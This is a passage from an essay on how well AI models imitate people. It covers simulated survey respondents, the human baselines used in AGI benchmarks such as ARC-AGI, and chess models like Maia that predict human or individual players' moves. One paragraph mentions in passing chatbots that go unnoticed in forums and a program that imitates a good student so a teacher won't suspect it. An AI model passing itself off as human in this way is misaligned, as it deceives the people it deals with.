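| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Naming the country helped every model, and three of the four did best when they predicted instead of playing a part. The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, where people's answers on prominent social values differed visibly from the models' default answers. The gains were concentrated in subjects such as religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. Asking in a country's language without naming the country did not help much, and it moved three of the models slightly further from the people who had answered in that language.

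A distance of 0.27 may be better than it sounds, because each model gave only one answer to each question in each version. In the police example, a model that answered "3" would be 0.28 from the town's real answers, and no other single answer would be closer. Wedgwood and colleagues' results therefore show whether a model can find the middle of a country's opinion, but not whether it would reproduce the disagreement among its people.

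### Too little variation within groups

When studies use language models to simulate many people, the simulated people usually disagree less than real people do. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), whose title uses Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" of public opinion, compared answers from GPT-4 and Llama models with those in a large American election survey. On abortion and immigration, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model gave almost uniform answers in at least 80 per cent of demographic subgroups, meaning that more than 95 per cent of a subgroup's simulated members chose the same option. The real subgroups were much more divided.

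Newer models have the same problem. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models the profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories and had them predict each person's satisfaction with life. Actual satisfaction rose by 0.22 points with each step up a ten-step income scale, and the models predicted a slightly steeper rise of 0.24 to 0.28 points. But their predictions varied too little among people with similar incomes. The actual standard deviation was 2.17 points, while the models' ranged from 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is 24 to 60 per cent too low.

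Even the best possible predictions would show some of this narrowing. Two people with the same profile may differ in satisfaction for reasons the profile leaves out, but the best single prediction is the same for both. If the profiles accounted for 16 per cent of the variance, the best possible predictions would have a standard deviation 60 per cent smaller than the real one, because 0.4 squared is 0.16. GPT's predictions could therefore be good forecasts and still make a poor simulated population. The predictions did reflect some of the real differences in variation between groups, since satisfaction varied most among the poorest people both in the survey and in all six sets of predictions.

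Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 per cent for real people and up to 67 per cent for a model.

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups and lose the variation within them for the same reason. Suppose a population is half liberal and half conservative, and 60 per cent of the liberals and 40 per cent of the conservatives agree with some statement. If a model gives every simulated person the majority answer of their group, all the simulated liberals agree and none of the simulated conservatives do. Half of the population agrees in both cases, but politics explains only 4 per cent of the variation in answers among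 the real people and all of it among the simulated ones.

Even the means are not always reliable. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), 22 new survey questions were ranked by simulated people's average answers, and the ranking matched the real one fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But the simulated people reported walking a few times a week on average, and real people a few times a month. The simulated people also agreed with one another too much. Further training on an earlier round of the survey helped the model identify the questions on which people disagree most, although it still underestimated how much they disagree.

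Other remedies change how researchers obtain the answers. In one study, a model estimated the real percentages more accurately when it stated them directly than when it produced 30 separate answers. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) proposes adding demographic information to the model. On two example questions, this method produced a spread of answers closer to the real one than several rival methods did.

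A researcher could also have the model state the percentages and then draw each simulated person's answers from them at random. This would restore the variation on each question, but, as with the coffee drinkers, separate draws would produce people whose answers don't fit together. When a model instead answers all the questions as one person, the answers tend to fit together too closely. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which simulated philosophers' views on different questions were too strongly correlated. It also cites a study in which a standard statistical method for drawing linked answers, without a language model, did as well as the best simulated respondents.

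## Average person, expert or neither: the human yardstick in AI evaluation

The imitation game and simulated surveys both judge a machine by whether it behaves as people do. Most AI evaluations instead check whether its answers are correct. Researchers run the machine on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare its score with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

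A machine can equal a human baseline without performing like any of the people it is compared with. Suppose everyone in a group solves the same 60 of 100 puzzles, and a machine solves the other 40 plus 20 of those 60. Both score 60, but anyone who saw which puzzles the machine got wrong would know that it wasn't a member of the group. A machine that solved all 100 would be just as easy to recognise.

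### What benchmarks owe to Turing

Comparing machines with people on a benchmark resembles Turing's game, but there is little evidence that the practice came from it. The clearest link is in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the mental tasks people can. The researchers start with the Turing test and reject it as a benchmark, because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool and because language models could already pass some versions. But they agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and they define AGI by what a machine can do.

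*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions Turing's article only in passing, as related work. It adapts psychological tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. Psychologists' habit of ranking people by intelligence goes back to Galton. Kabbach credits him with redefining intelligence as something some people have more of than others, rather than something all people share.

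Some tests named after Turing share little with his imitation game except the name. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test", which Morris and colleagues also review, gives an AI system $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million, and nobody has to mistake the system for a person.

In chess, Turing influenced how the machines work more than how people judge them. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the classic design of chess programs to a 1952 paper by Turing. A program with this design looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position it reaches. Deep Blue used the design when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue only had to win, whereas Turing's own chess experiment called for poor players and a judge who had to work out which opponent was the machine.

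### Which people set the standard

Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, point out that this does not specify which tasks or which people, and they answer with a scale of five levels.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
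| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" here means having the relevant skill, so a machine's English writing is compared only with that of people literate and fluent in English. This can raise the standard a great deal. If one adult in ten can program, the median programmer is better at programming than 95 per cent of all adults. To count as a Competent AGI, a system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging overall, although it was already Competent at short essays and simple coding.

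*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal, recommends comparing the machine with a broader group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. These people would do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. The researchers would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the machine beats on each of ten faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition.

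Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This understates the achievement because few people are above the median on everything, just as none of the 4,063 airmen Daniels studied was average on every measurement. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true proportion is higher, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be only about one in 11. A machine with this profile would be more consistently capable than nearly everyone in the sample, though many people would still beat it on some faculty.

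For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI system counts as AGI if it has at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a "well-educated adult" and is at least as good at using them. They divide the total score equally among ten abilities. In October 2025 they scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

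A score of 100 per cent on the tests used by Hendrycks and colleagues is well above what most well-educated adults could manage. One way for a model to earn its physics marks is to get the top grade in two Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at the end of school. That grade often puts a candidate in about the top fifth of those who sit the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every area they test, not just someone with a degree. They also warn against relying on the total, since a system could score 90 per cent and still be unable to remember anything new.

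Many researchers use the people they were able to recruit as their human reference. *VISTA* (2026), which tests software that helps models to reason about visual games and puzzles, uses a different reference for each of its three benchmarks. The first is how members of the public play a game the first time they see it, the second is the median score of 106 people recruited online, and the third is the average accuracy of 16 adults with university degrees. A reader who saw all three labelled only "human" on a chart would not know how different the groups were.

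### One score, several human levels

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which requires no specialist knowledge.

The first version of the benchmark had a weak human baseline. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried its private puzzles and scored 97 and 98 per cent. Later studies tested far more people on the public puzzles. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited online tried each puzzle, and 98.8 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. The average participant solved only 64 per cent of the puzzles in the public evaluation set. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) complained in *ARC-AGI-2* that such studies differed in their participants, motivation, time limits and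 interfaces, so they ran their own tests for the new version.

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in a conference room. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The researchers kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. The benchmark's leaderboard then listed the "human panel" at 100 per cent.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, explains why this figure is misleading. It means only that at least two people solved each puzzle, and the post's author knew of nobody who had solved them all. On the 120 puzzles used to rank commercial models, nine or ten people tried each puzzle and about 4.8 solved it on average, a success rate of between 48 and 53 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent on the same puzzles.

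| Human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 | Human score | GPT-5.2, at 52.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant on the puzzles used to rank models | 48–53% | About level or slightly above |
| Average person, according to the benchmark's website | 60% | Below |
| All attempts, including those at easier training puzzles | 66% | Below |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% | Far below |

A group of quite ordinary solvers can produce a panel score of 100 per cent. Suppose ten people try every puzzle and each has an even chance of solving it. About 99 per cent of the puzzles will be solved by at least two people, though not always the same two. If the researchers discard the other puzzles, the panel's score is 100 per cent, although the average member's score is still about 50 per cent.

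The panel's score shows that every puzzle is within some people's ability, which is useful to know if machines can't solve it. The average score is the right comparison for judging whether a machine is better than a typical person, but this one may be too low. Participants had limited time and earned money for each success, so the best way to earn more was to abandon hard puzzles quickly. The selection rule also let in some puzzles that very few people can solve. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26 per cent chance that at least two of nine testers will.

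Models have since far surpassed the average person. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored over 90 per cent, as Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the benchmark's 2026 competition scored 91.25 per cent. That is still below the human panel's score, but it would be odd to conclude that these systems are worse than people at the puzzles.

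### The median player who finished

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scores each level by dividing the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the machine took and squaring the result (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it scores 25 per cent.

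The baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation later replaced this with the median player, because one lucky choice early in a level could give the second-best player a total that nobody else could reach. If the second-best player took 20 actions on a level, while the median player and a machine both took 30, the machine would score 44 per cent under the old baseline and 100 per cent under the new one. At the time, the switch and a looser limit on the score for each level together raised the scores of people and models by only about half a percentage point.

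The "median player" is also better than the median participant, because the baseline for each level includes only people who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public and gives results for the 25 public games. Those results total 342 attempts, and people finished the game in 145 of them, or 42 per cent. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. Two games had only two finishers each, out of 14 players in one and 12 in the other, so the baseline for the last level of each comes from two people. The public games are meant to be easier than the private ones that determine a model's official score.

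These figures contradict the common belief that ARC-AGI-3 is easy for everyone. Alberto, for example, writes that people reliably score above 90 per cent. But a player who doesn't finish a game can't score that high, because the benchmark caps the score by the number of levels completed. In a ten-level game, someone who fails only the last level gets at most 82 per cent.

Machines improved on ARC-AGI-3 even faster than on its predecessor. Frontier models scored under 1 per cent when it came out in March 2026, and GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. When it scored 99.9 per cent, the model needed fewer actions than the median player on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 per cent.

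The two scores for GPT-6 Astra came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software that surrounds a model and controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. The standard harness lets a model keep notes from one move to the next. The other, adapted to OpenAI's models, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. The standard harness treats all models alike, but the adapted one arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

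The lower score also looks further from human performance than it is. A machine that finished every level with equal efficiency would score 62.7 per cent if it took about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline. Many of the human participants didn't finish.

### Beating a professional

A match against a champion avoids the problem of choosing a sample. In Seoul in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professional players of the board game Go. Plaat recounts that experts had expected programs to need at least another ten years to reach that level.

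AlphaGo was measured against one person, Lee Sedol, but its task was to defeat him rather than imitate him. A perfect imitation of Lee would have won about half of its games against him. Commentators described some of AlphaGo's moves as highly surprising, which suggests that an interrogator who knew Lee's games might well have told the two players apart.

Five games against one person are enough to show that a program belongs among the best, but not that it is better than everyone. Morris and colleagues therefore put Deep Blue and AlphaGo in the Exceptional category and reserve Superhuman for programs such as AlphaZero and Stockfish. Testing a machine against a champion is also hard to do outside games, because most professions have no world champion and no agreed way to rank their members. Evaluators comparing a machine with lawyers or nurses have to recruit a sample and defend their choice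 of people.

### Whether to aim at people at all

Patrick Hayes and Ken Ford objected that half of all people would fail Turing's game. They also thought that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless, and that the Turing test had become a burden on the field. In a passage that Kabbach quotes from their 1995 paper, they say that the most useful programs are often valuable "exactly by virtue of their lack of humanity". Accounting software, for example, would be less useful if it made arithmetic mistakes as often as people do.

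This is a strong objection to imitation as a general goal for AI. It is weaker against benchmarks, which don't reward human mistakes, but it still raises the question of why people should be the standard. A calculator's users need it to be accurate, whether or not it beats the median adult. A human baseline is useful when people would otherwise do the job, and it should then reflect how they would do it. Morris and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars. Most drivers would otherwise have modern safety aids, so comparing the car with a driver who has none would make the car look better than it should.

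Kabbach turns the complaint into a distinction between two projects, using "artificial intelligence" to mean modelling normal human behaviour and "artificial smartness" to mean modelling behaviour that is correct or exceptional. For example, a model of normal spelling would make the mistakes people usually make, while a smart one would make none. By this definition, nearly every system now called artificial intelligence is artificial smartness, and the benchmarks above measure smartness too. The new terms are unlikely to catch on, but they help explain how a model can outperform most people and still be a poor model of them. Kabbach doesn't think either project is more useful in itself, because usefulness depends on the purpose.

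The economist Erik Brynjolfsson raised a different objection in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argued that machines built to match human abilities tend to replace workers, who then lose bargaining power to the machines' owners. Machines that do what people can't are more likely to make workers more productive and leave them with a share of the gains. He thought researchers, businesses and governments all had too much incentive to pursue the first kind.

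Brynjolfsson's argument is about machines matching what people can do, whether or not they imitate how people do it. Software that never makes an arithmetical mistake threatens a bookkeeper's job more than software that makes human ones. So a designer could give up Turing's game and still fall into the trap he warns about. Brynjolfsson is also one of the many co-authors of *A Definition of AGI*, which measures machines against a well-educated adult. This is consistent with his warning, because researchers can measure how close machines are to human ability without recommending that anyone aim for it. *A Definition of AGI* explicitly says that its score does not directly predict automation.

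### When human limits are the point

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended an ordinary human standard in 1991. He thought that to pass Turing's test a machine should be able to do many, perhaps all, of the things a real person can do. When it was suggested that the machine should match Einstein, he called this "a rather high standard", since almost all of us would fail it too. This is a good answer to anyone who says that a machine can't think until it produces great physics. It also counts against using champions or the combined successes of a panel to decide whether a machine has reached human level. But it doesn't address Hayes and Ford's question of why anyone would build a machine with ordinary human limits.

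One reason to build a machine that performs like an average person is to study how people think. Turing wrote to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that he was more interested in producing models of the brain's action than in practical applications of computing. A model of how people add should be slow and make mistakes where people do, because its errors are evidence about whether it works as they do. A psychologist couldn't use a program that adds perfectly to learn why people forget to carry.

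There are commercial reasons too. Fostel, who imagined the alien robot that was too clever to pass the Turing test, thought the test might be useful to makers of household robots. He expected that nobody would want a vacuum cleaner that spoke better English than they did, or a babysitting robot that made the parents look bad. Designers of computer games deliberately weaken the player's opponents, since few people enjoy a game they can never win. Kabbach mentions chatbots that have to go unnoticed in an online forum, which many forum members would object to, and a program that imitates a good student. The program should do better than average but not perfectly, because a teacher would suspect perfect work.

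These uses need different kinds of mistakes. A weakened opponent in a computer game can make almost any mistake that doesn't look stupid, and the babysitting robot only has to be a little less impressive than two particular parents. A program meant to pass as a good student has to make the mistakes that good students make or, if the teacher already knows the student's work, the mistakes that this student would make. A chess coach preparing a pupil for a particular opponent also needs a program that makes that opponent's mistakes, because the average player of the same strength may go wrong in quite different positions.

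## From the average chess player to one particular player

Chess websites record every move of billions of games and give each player a rating. Researchers can use these records to measure how much better a model of one player predicts that player's moves than a model of the average player at the same level does. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75 per cent of the time. On Lichess, the free site that supplied most of the data in this section, the mean rating was about 1525 in 2020, and one player in ten was above 2000.

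### Predicting the human move

People who want a chess program they can beat usually take a strong one and limit how far it looks ahead. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether this makes a program play like a weaker human. They measured move-matching accuracy, the percentage of positions in which the program picks the move the human played. They excluded the first five moves on each side, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

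Limiting how far Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, looked ahead did not make its moves more like a human's. Its versions matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves, and those that looked furthest ahead were the best predictors at almost every skill level, even for weak players. A weakened program may lose as often as a beginner, but it makes different mistakes.

The researchers then built Maia. They started from the design of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, but trained theirs on human games to predict the human's move instead of the best one. They made nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each is a population-level model because it pools the games of everyone in its band. Maia doesn't look ahead. When the researchers added lookahead, its accuracy fell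 by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The table shows the rating band in which each model did best. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero. A Stockfish version's depth is how many moves ahead it searches, counting both sides' moves.

| Model | Highest move-matching accuracy | Band in which it was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
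| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |

Each version of Maia predicted moves most accurately for players rated near those in its training games, which none of the weakened programs did reliably. But Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 still chose the same move in 65 per cent of positions, even though the players in their training games were 800 rating points apart.

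An accuracy of 53 per cent is better than it sounds, because no model could reach 100. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a successor to Maia, points out that even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. Nobody knows what the limit is. Measuring how often players repeat their moves in the same position would help to estimate it, but few positions after the opening come up twice for the same player.

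### Stronger than the players it learned from

Maia always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which can make it stronger than the players it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

Suppose 100 players face the same position. Forty find the best move, and the other 60 split evenly among six different mistakes. The best move is the most common one, so the model always plays it, while a typical player finds it only 40 per cent of the time. In a game with ten such positions, the player gets about four right and the model gets all ten.

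The committee helps only when people make different mistakes. If 40 players find the best move but 45 fall into the same trap, the model falls into the trap every time, so it plays worse than the average player in that position.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this effect by training chess models only on games by players below a certain rating. One model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players up to 1300 both reached about 1500 when they almost always chose the likeliest move. A third, trained on players up to 1500, did not exceed 1500. The researchers think this is because stronger players disagree less, so choosing the most common move removes fewer individual mistakes. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that picks each move as often as the players do can't outdo the best of them, because its expected result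 is the average of theirs.

Maia's ratings on Lichess only partly support the claim that each version is stronger than its training band. Maia 1100 was rated 1432 in blitz (fast games), 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical (the slowest), all far above 1100. Maia 1500 was rated 1665 in rapid. But Maia 1900 was rated only 1686 in blitz in one snapshot of its profile and 1591 in another. The weakest and strongest versions were therefore about 160 to 250 points apart in blitz, although their training bands were 800 apart.

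Maia 1900 may do badly partly because strong players work out what will happen several moves ahead, and Maia doesn't. Its opponents may also have learned to exploit it. According to the project's page, *maia chess*, the models play the same move every time in a given position, so someone who finds a winning line could use it again. The developers give the bots a selection of openings to vary their play.

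A controlled experiment in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer comparison. Several systems played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. One system used whichever Maia model was closest in rating to the opponent. The others were versions of Allie, a newer model that takes both players' ratings into account.

| System | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
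|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling moves at the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, always playing the likeliest move of a 2500-rated player | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, sampling with some looking ahead | 1196 | 2528 |

Against players rated 1100, Allie came within 34 points of their level when it sampled its moves, while Maia was 151 points too strong. Against players rated 2500, two versions of Allie imitated a 2500-rated player without looking ahead. The version that always chose the most likely move was 124 points stronger than the one that sampled, but it was still far too weak. Allie matched these players only when it also looked ahead, which it did for longer in positions where it expected a human to think for longer.

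As with the groups that chose between A and B, sampling is better for imitating people than for predicting them, and it keeps the mistakes that the committee would have outvoted. But a model that samples from all players at a given level still doesn't reproduce any one player's mistakes.

### Learning one player's moves

Two years after Maia, several of its makers tried to model individual players. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger improvement than they had expected. They had doubted that players at the same level differed enough for a model to learn the differences.

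They chose 400 Lichess players with ratings between 1000 and 2000, each of whom had played at least 20,000 games. For each player, they took these steps:

1. They divided the player's games at random, using 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for checking progress during training and 10 per cent for the final test. They also set aside the player's most recent month of games as a second test.
2. They copied Maia 1900, which already knew how people generally play.
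3. They fine-tuned the copy, which means that they continued its training on the one player's games, making small adjustments throughout the network.
4. They measured how often the adjusted copy predicted the player's moves in the test games, and compared it with the version of Maia closest to the player's rating.

On average, the individual-level models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate, which is one more correct prediction in every 20 to 25 moves. Results on the most recent games were similar.

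Unexpectedly, a model of a 1500-rated player worked about equally well whichever version of Maia the researchers copied as its starting point, but a network with random starting values did much worse. The player's own games were evidently enough to correct for a starting model from the wrong rating band, but not enough for a network to learn from scratch everything that chess players have in common.

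A model could also do well by memorising a player's favourite openings, so the researchers looked at later moves. By the fifteenth move on each side, only about 0.02 per cent of test positions had occurred in the training games, yet the individual-level models still predicted moves clearly better than Maia did. Their advantage held for moves of every quality, from the best to serious mistakes.

The gain depended heavily on how much the player had played. The next table includes extra players with fewer games.

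| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Individual-level model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

With 1,000 of a player's games to train on, the fine-tuned network modeled that player less well than the population-level model did. The researchers suspect that it had learned chance features of those games as if they were the player's habits. Early attempts to model grandmasters, the highest rank of player, did not bring the same gains either. The researchers think this is because the best players usually choose nearly perfect moves, which ordinary chess programs already predict well.

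### Recognising players by their mistakes

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also used the 400 models to identify players. They took a set of games by one unnamed player, had every model predict the moves, and picked the player whose model was right most often. A random guess would be right 0.25 per cent of the time.

| Games available | All moves | Without the first 5 moves on each side | Without the first 15 moves on each side |
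|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Openings help a lot in identifying a player, especially when few games are available. But with 100 games, the method still picked the right player out of 400 more than half the time using only the later moves.

A gain of 4 or 5 percentage points allows near-perfect identification when there are enough games to compare. Suppose a player's own model predicts 55 per cent of the player's moves, and another player's model predicts 50 per cent. In one game of 30 moves, the models would predict about 16.5 and 15 moves correctly, and luck could easily reverse the order. Over 100 such games, they would predict about 1,650 and 1,500, and luck would typically change each total by only about 27.

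The most revealing test used only mistakes, meaning moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. About 35 per cent of moves were mistakes. Accuracy in identifying players from 100 games rose from 98.3 per cent with all moves to 98.9 per cent with mistakes alone. That is only two or three more players out of 400, so it doesn't prove that mistakes work better, but they worked at least as well with about a third of the data. Mistakes help identify a player because there are many ways to go wrong, while players who find the best move can't be told apart by it.

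The size of a player's mistakes is almost no help in identifying the player. A simpler program that was given how much each move worsened the player's position, but not the move itself, identified at most 1.4 per cent of players. Two people can therefore have the same rating and lose about as much through their mistakes, yet make different mistakes. A model of the average player at that rating will capture how badly both of them play, but not which mistakes each of them tends to make.

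A coach could compare a player's own model with Maia. If the player's model predicts a mistake and Maia doesn't, other people at that level probably avoid it, so the player can probably learn to avoid it too. The same information would help an opponent. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call a model that imitates a specific person a "mimetic model". They mention that someone could practise against one before meeting the person, among other uses that raise ethical questions.

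However, identifying a player is easier than imitating one. The right model only has to predict the player's moves better than 399 others do. Even with 40,000 games to learn from, the models failed to predict about 42 per cent of moves.

### From 5,000 games to 20

Hardly anyone plays enough chess for this method. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and reports that fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have played that many games. At that rate, each of the 400 players in the earlier study had spent at least 4,000 hours playing on the site.

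The Maia4All system needs far fewer games because it learns from other people how individuals tend to differ. It builds on Maia-2, which uses one network for all skill levels. Maia-2 represents each of 11 rating bands as a list of numbers, and changing the list changes how the network plays.

Tang and colleagues first replaced the 11 lists with one for each of many "prototype" players, who had long records and came equally from all the bands. They then retrained the whole network on these players' games, which made it more sensitive to differences between individuals. To model a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose play is most similar and averages their lists. The system then adjusts only this averaged list to fit the new player's games. Adjusting so little reduces the risk of fitting chance patterns in those games instead of the player's habits.

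| Move-matching accuracy for new players | 20 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, using only the player's rating | 51.46% | 51.46% |
| Maia-2, fitted directly to the player | 51.89% | 51.95% |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's rating band | 52.49% | 53.08% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.22% | 53.65% |

With 20 games, Maia4All gained about 1.8 points over Maia-2, as much as the older method gained over Maia with 5,000 games. The comparison is rough because the players and starting models differed. The improvement in log loss was also modest, from about 2.18 to 2.10 bits per move.

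In the last row, the first 20 games brought most of the improvement, and another 480 added less than half a point. Twenty games seem to be enough to find people who play similarly, but not to learn much about how the player differs from them. Maia4All is therefore partly a model of a type of player, somewhere between the average of a rating band and a full model of one person. The older method gained 4 points or more, but only for players with at least 20,000 games.

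### A better model of everyone

Population-level models have improved too. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a network that treats the 64 squares of the board as separate items and learns how they relate, for instance that a rook on one square can reach another. The version that predicts human moves, Maia-3, also receives both players' ratings and the seven previous positions. On a standard set of 884,049 positions, it matched 57.1 per cent of human moves, the highest figure so far on that set.

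| Model | Move-matching accuracy on the same positions |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie, with looking ahead | 55.9% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Nearest Maia | 51.6% |

Maia-3 is 5.5 points ahead of the original Maia, a bigger improvement than most players in the 2022 study got from a model of their own. The two studies tested different players, so this doesn't show that a good population-level model beats an individual-level one. But the individual-level models' gain of 4 or 5 points was measured against Maia, and under the mutual-information rule, the right baseline is the best possible population-level model. Some of that gain may have come from learning general facts about human play that Maia had missed.

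The gain could also shrink because a model may be able to infer something about a player during a game, even without data from that player's other games. Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when Monroe and colleagues gave it earlier positions from the same game. They suggest that a player's previous moves can reveal plans and weaknesses.

### Simulated games between real players

If separate models of two people are good enough, a simulated game between the models should resemble the games the two people play. In September 2026, Hanna's *Amadeus* tested this with eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, Hikaru Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana. The eight form 28 pairs, and Hanna withheld all the games they had played against one another. Each player's model learned only from games against outsiders.

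The published Chessformer model might have been trained on the withheld games, so Hanna trained a new base model with the same design and adapted it to elite play. He then personalised it in two ways. One method replaced the numbers that represent a player's rating with numbers fitted to that player. The other changed the probabilities of the base model's five most likely moves to suit the player's style.

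Both methods captured differences between individual players. In games the models had not seen, each of the eight players' moves fitted that player's own model better than the other seven models. But the improvement over a model of a generic elite player was only about 0.01 bits per move, much less than Maia4All gained for ordinary players. This fits the earlier difficulty with grandmasters, who mostly agree on what to play.

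Hanna then simulated 10,000 games for each pair and compared them with 1,609 real ones. He used total variation distance, as in the police example, separately for the results (win, draw or loss) and the families of openings, such as the Sicilian Defence.

| Distance from the real games | Two generic elite players | Fitted player numbers | Adjusted top five moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
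| Opening families | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Fitting the player numbers brought the results slightly closer to the real ones but barely changed the openings. Adjusting the top five moves improved the openings much more but did not improve the results. After seeing these figures, Hanna tried combining the two, which kept most of both improvements.

To check that the improvement depended on the right people, Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight identities, so that Carlsen's model might play in Nakamura's place. When the models adjusted the top five moves, the correct assignment matched the real openings better than any other. For results, it ranked 143rd with the fitted numbers, well above chance, but only 8,096th with the adjusted moves.

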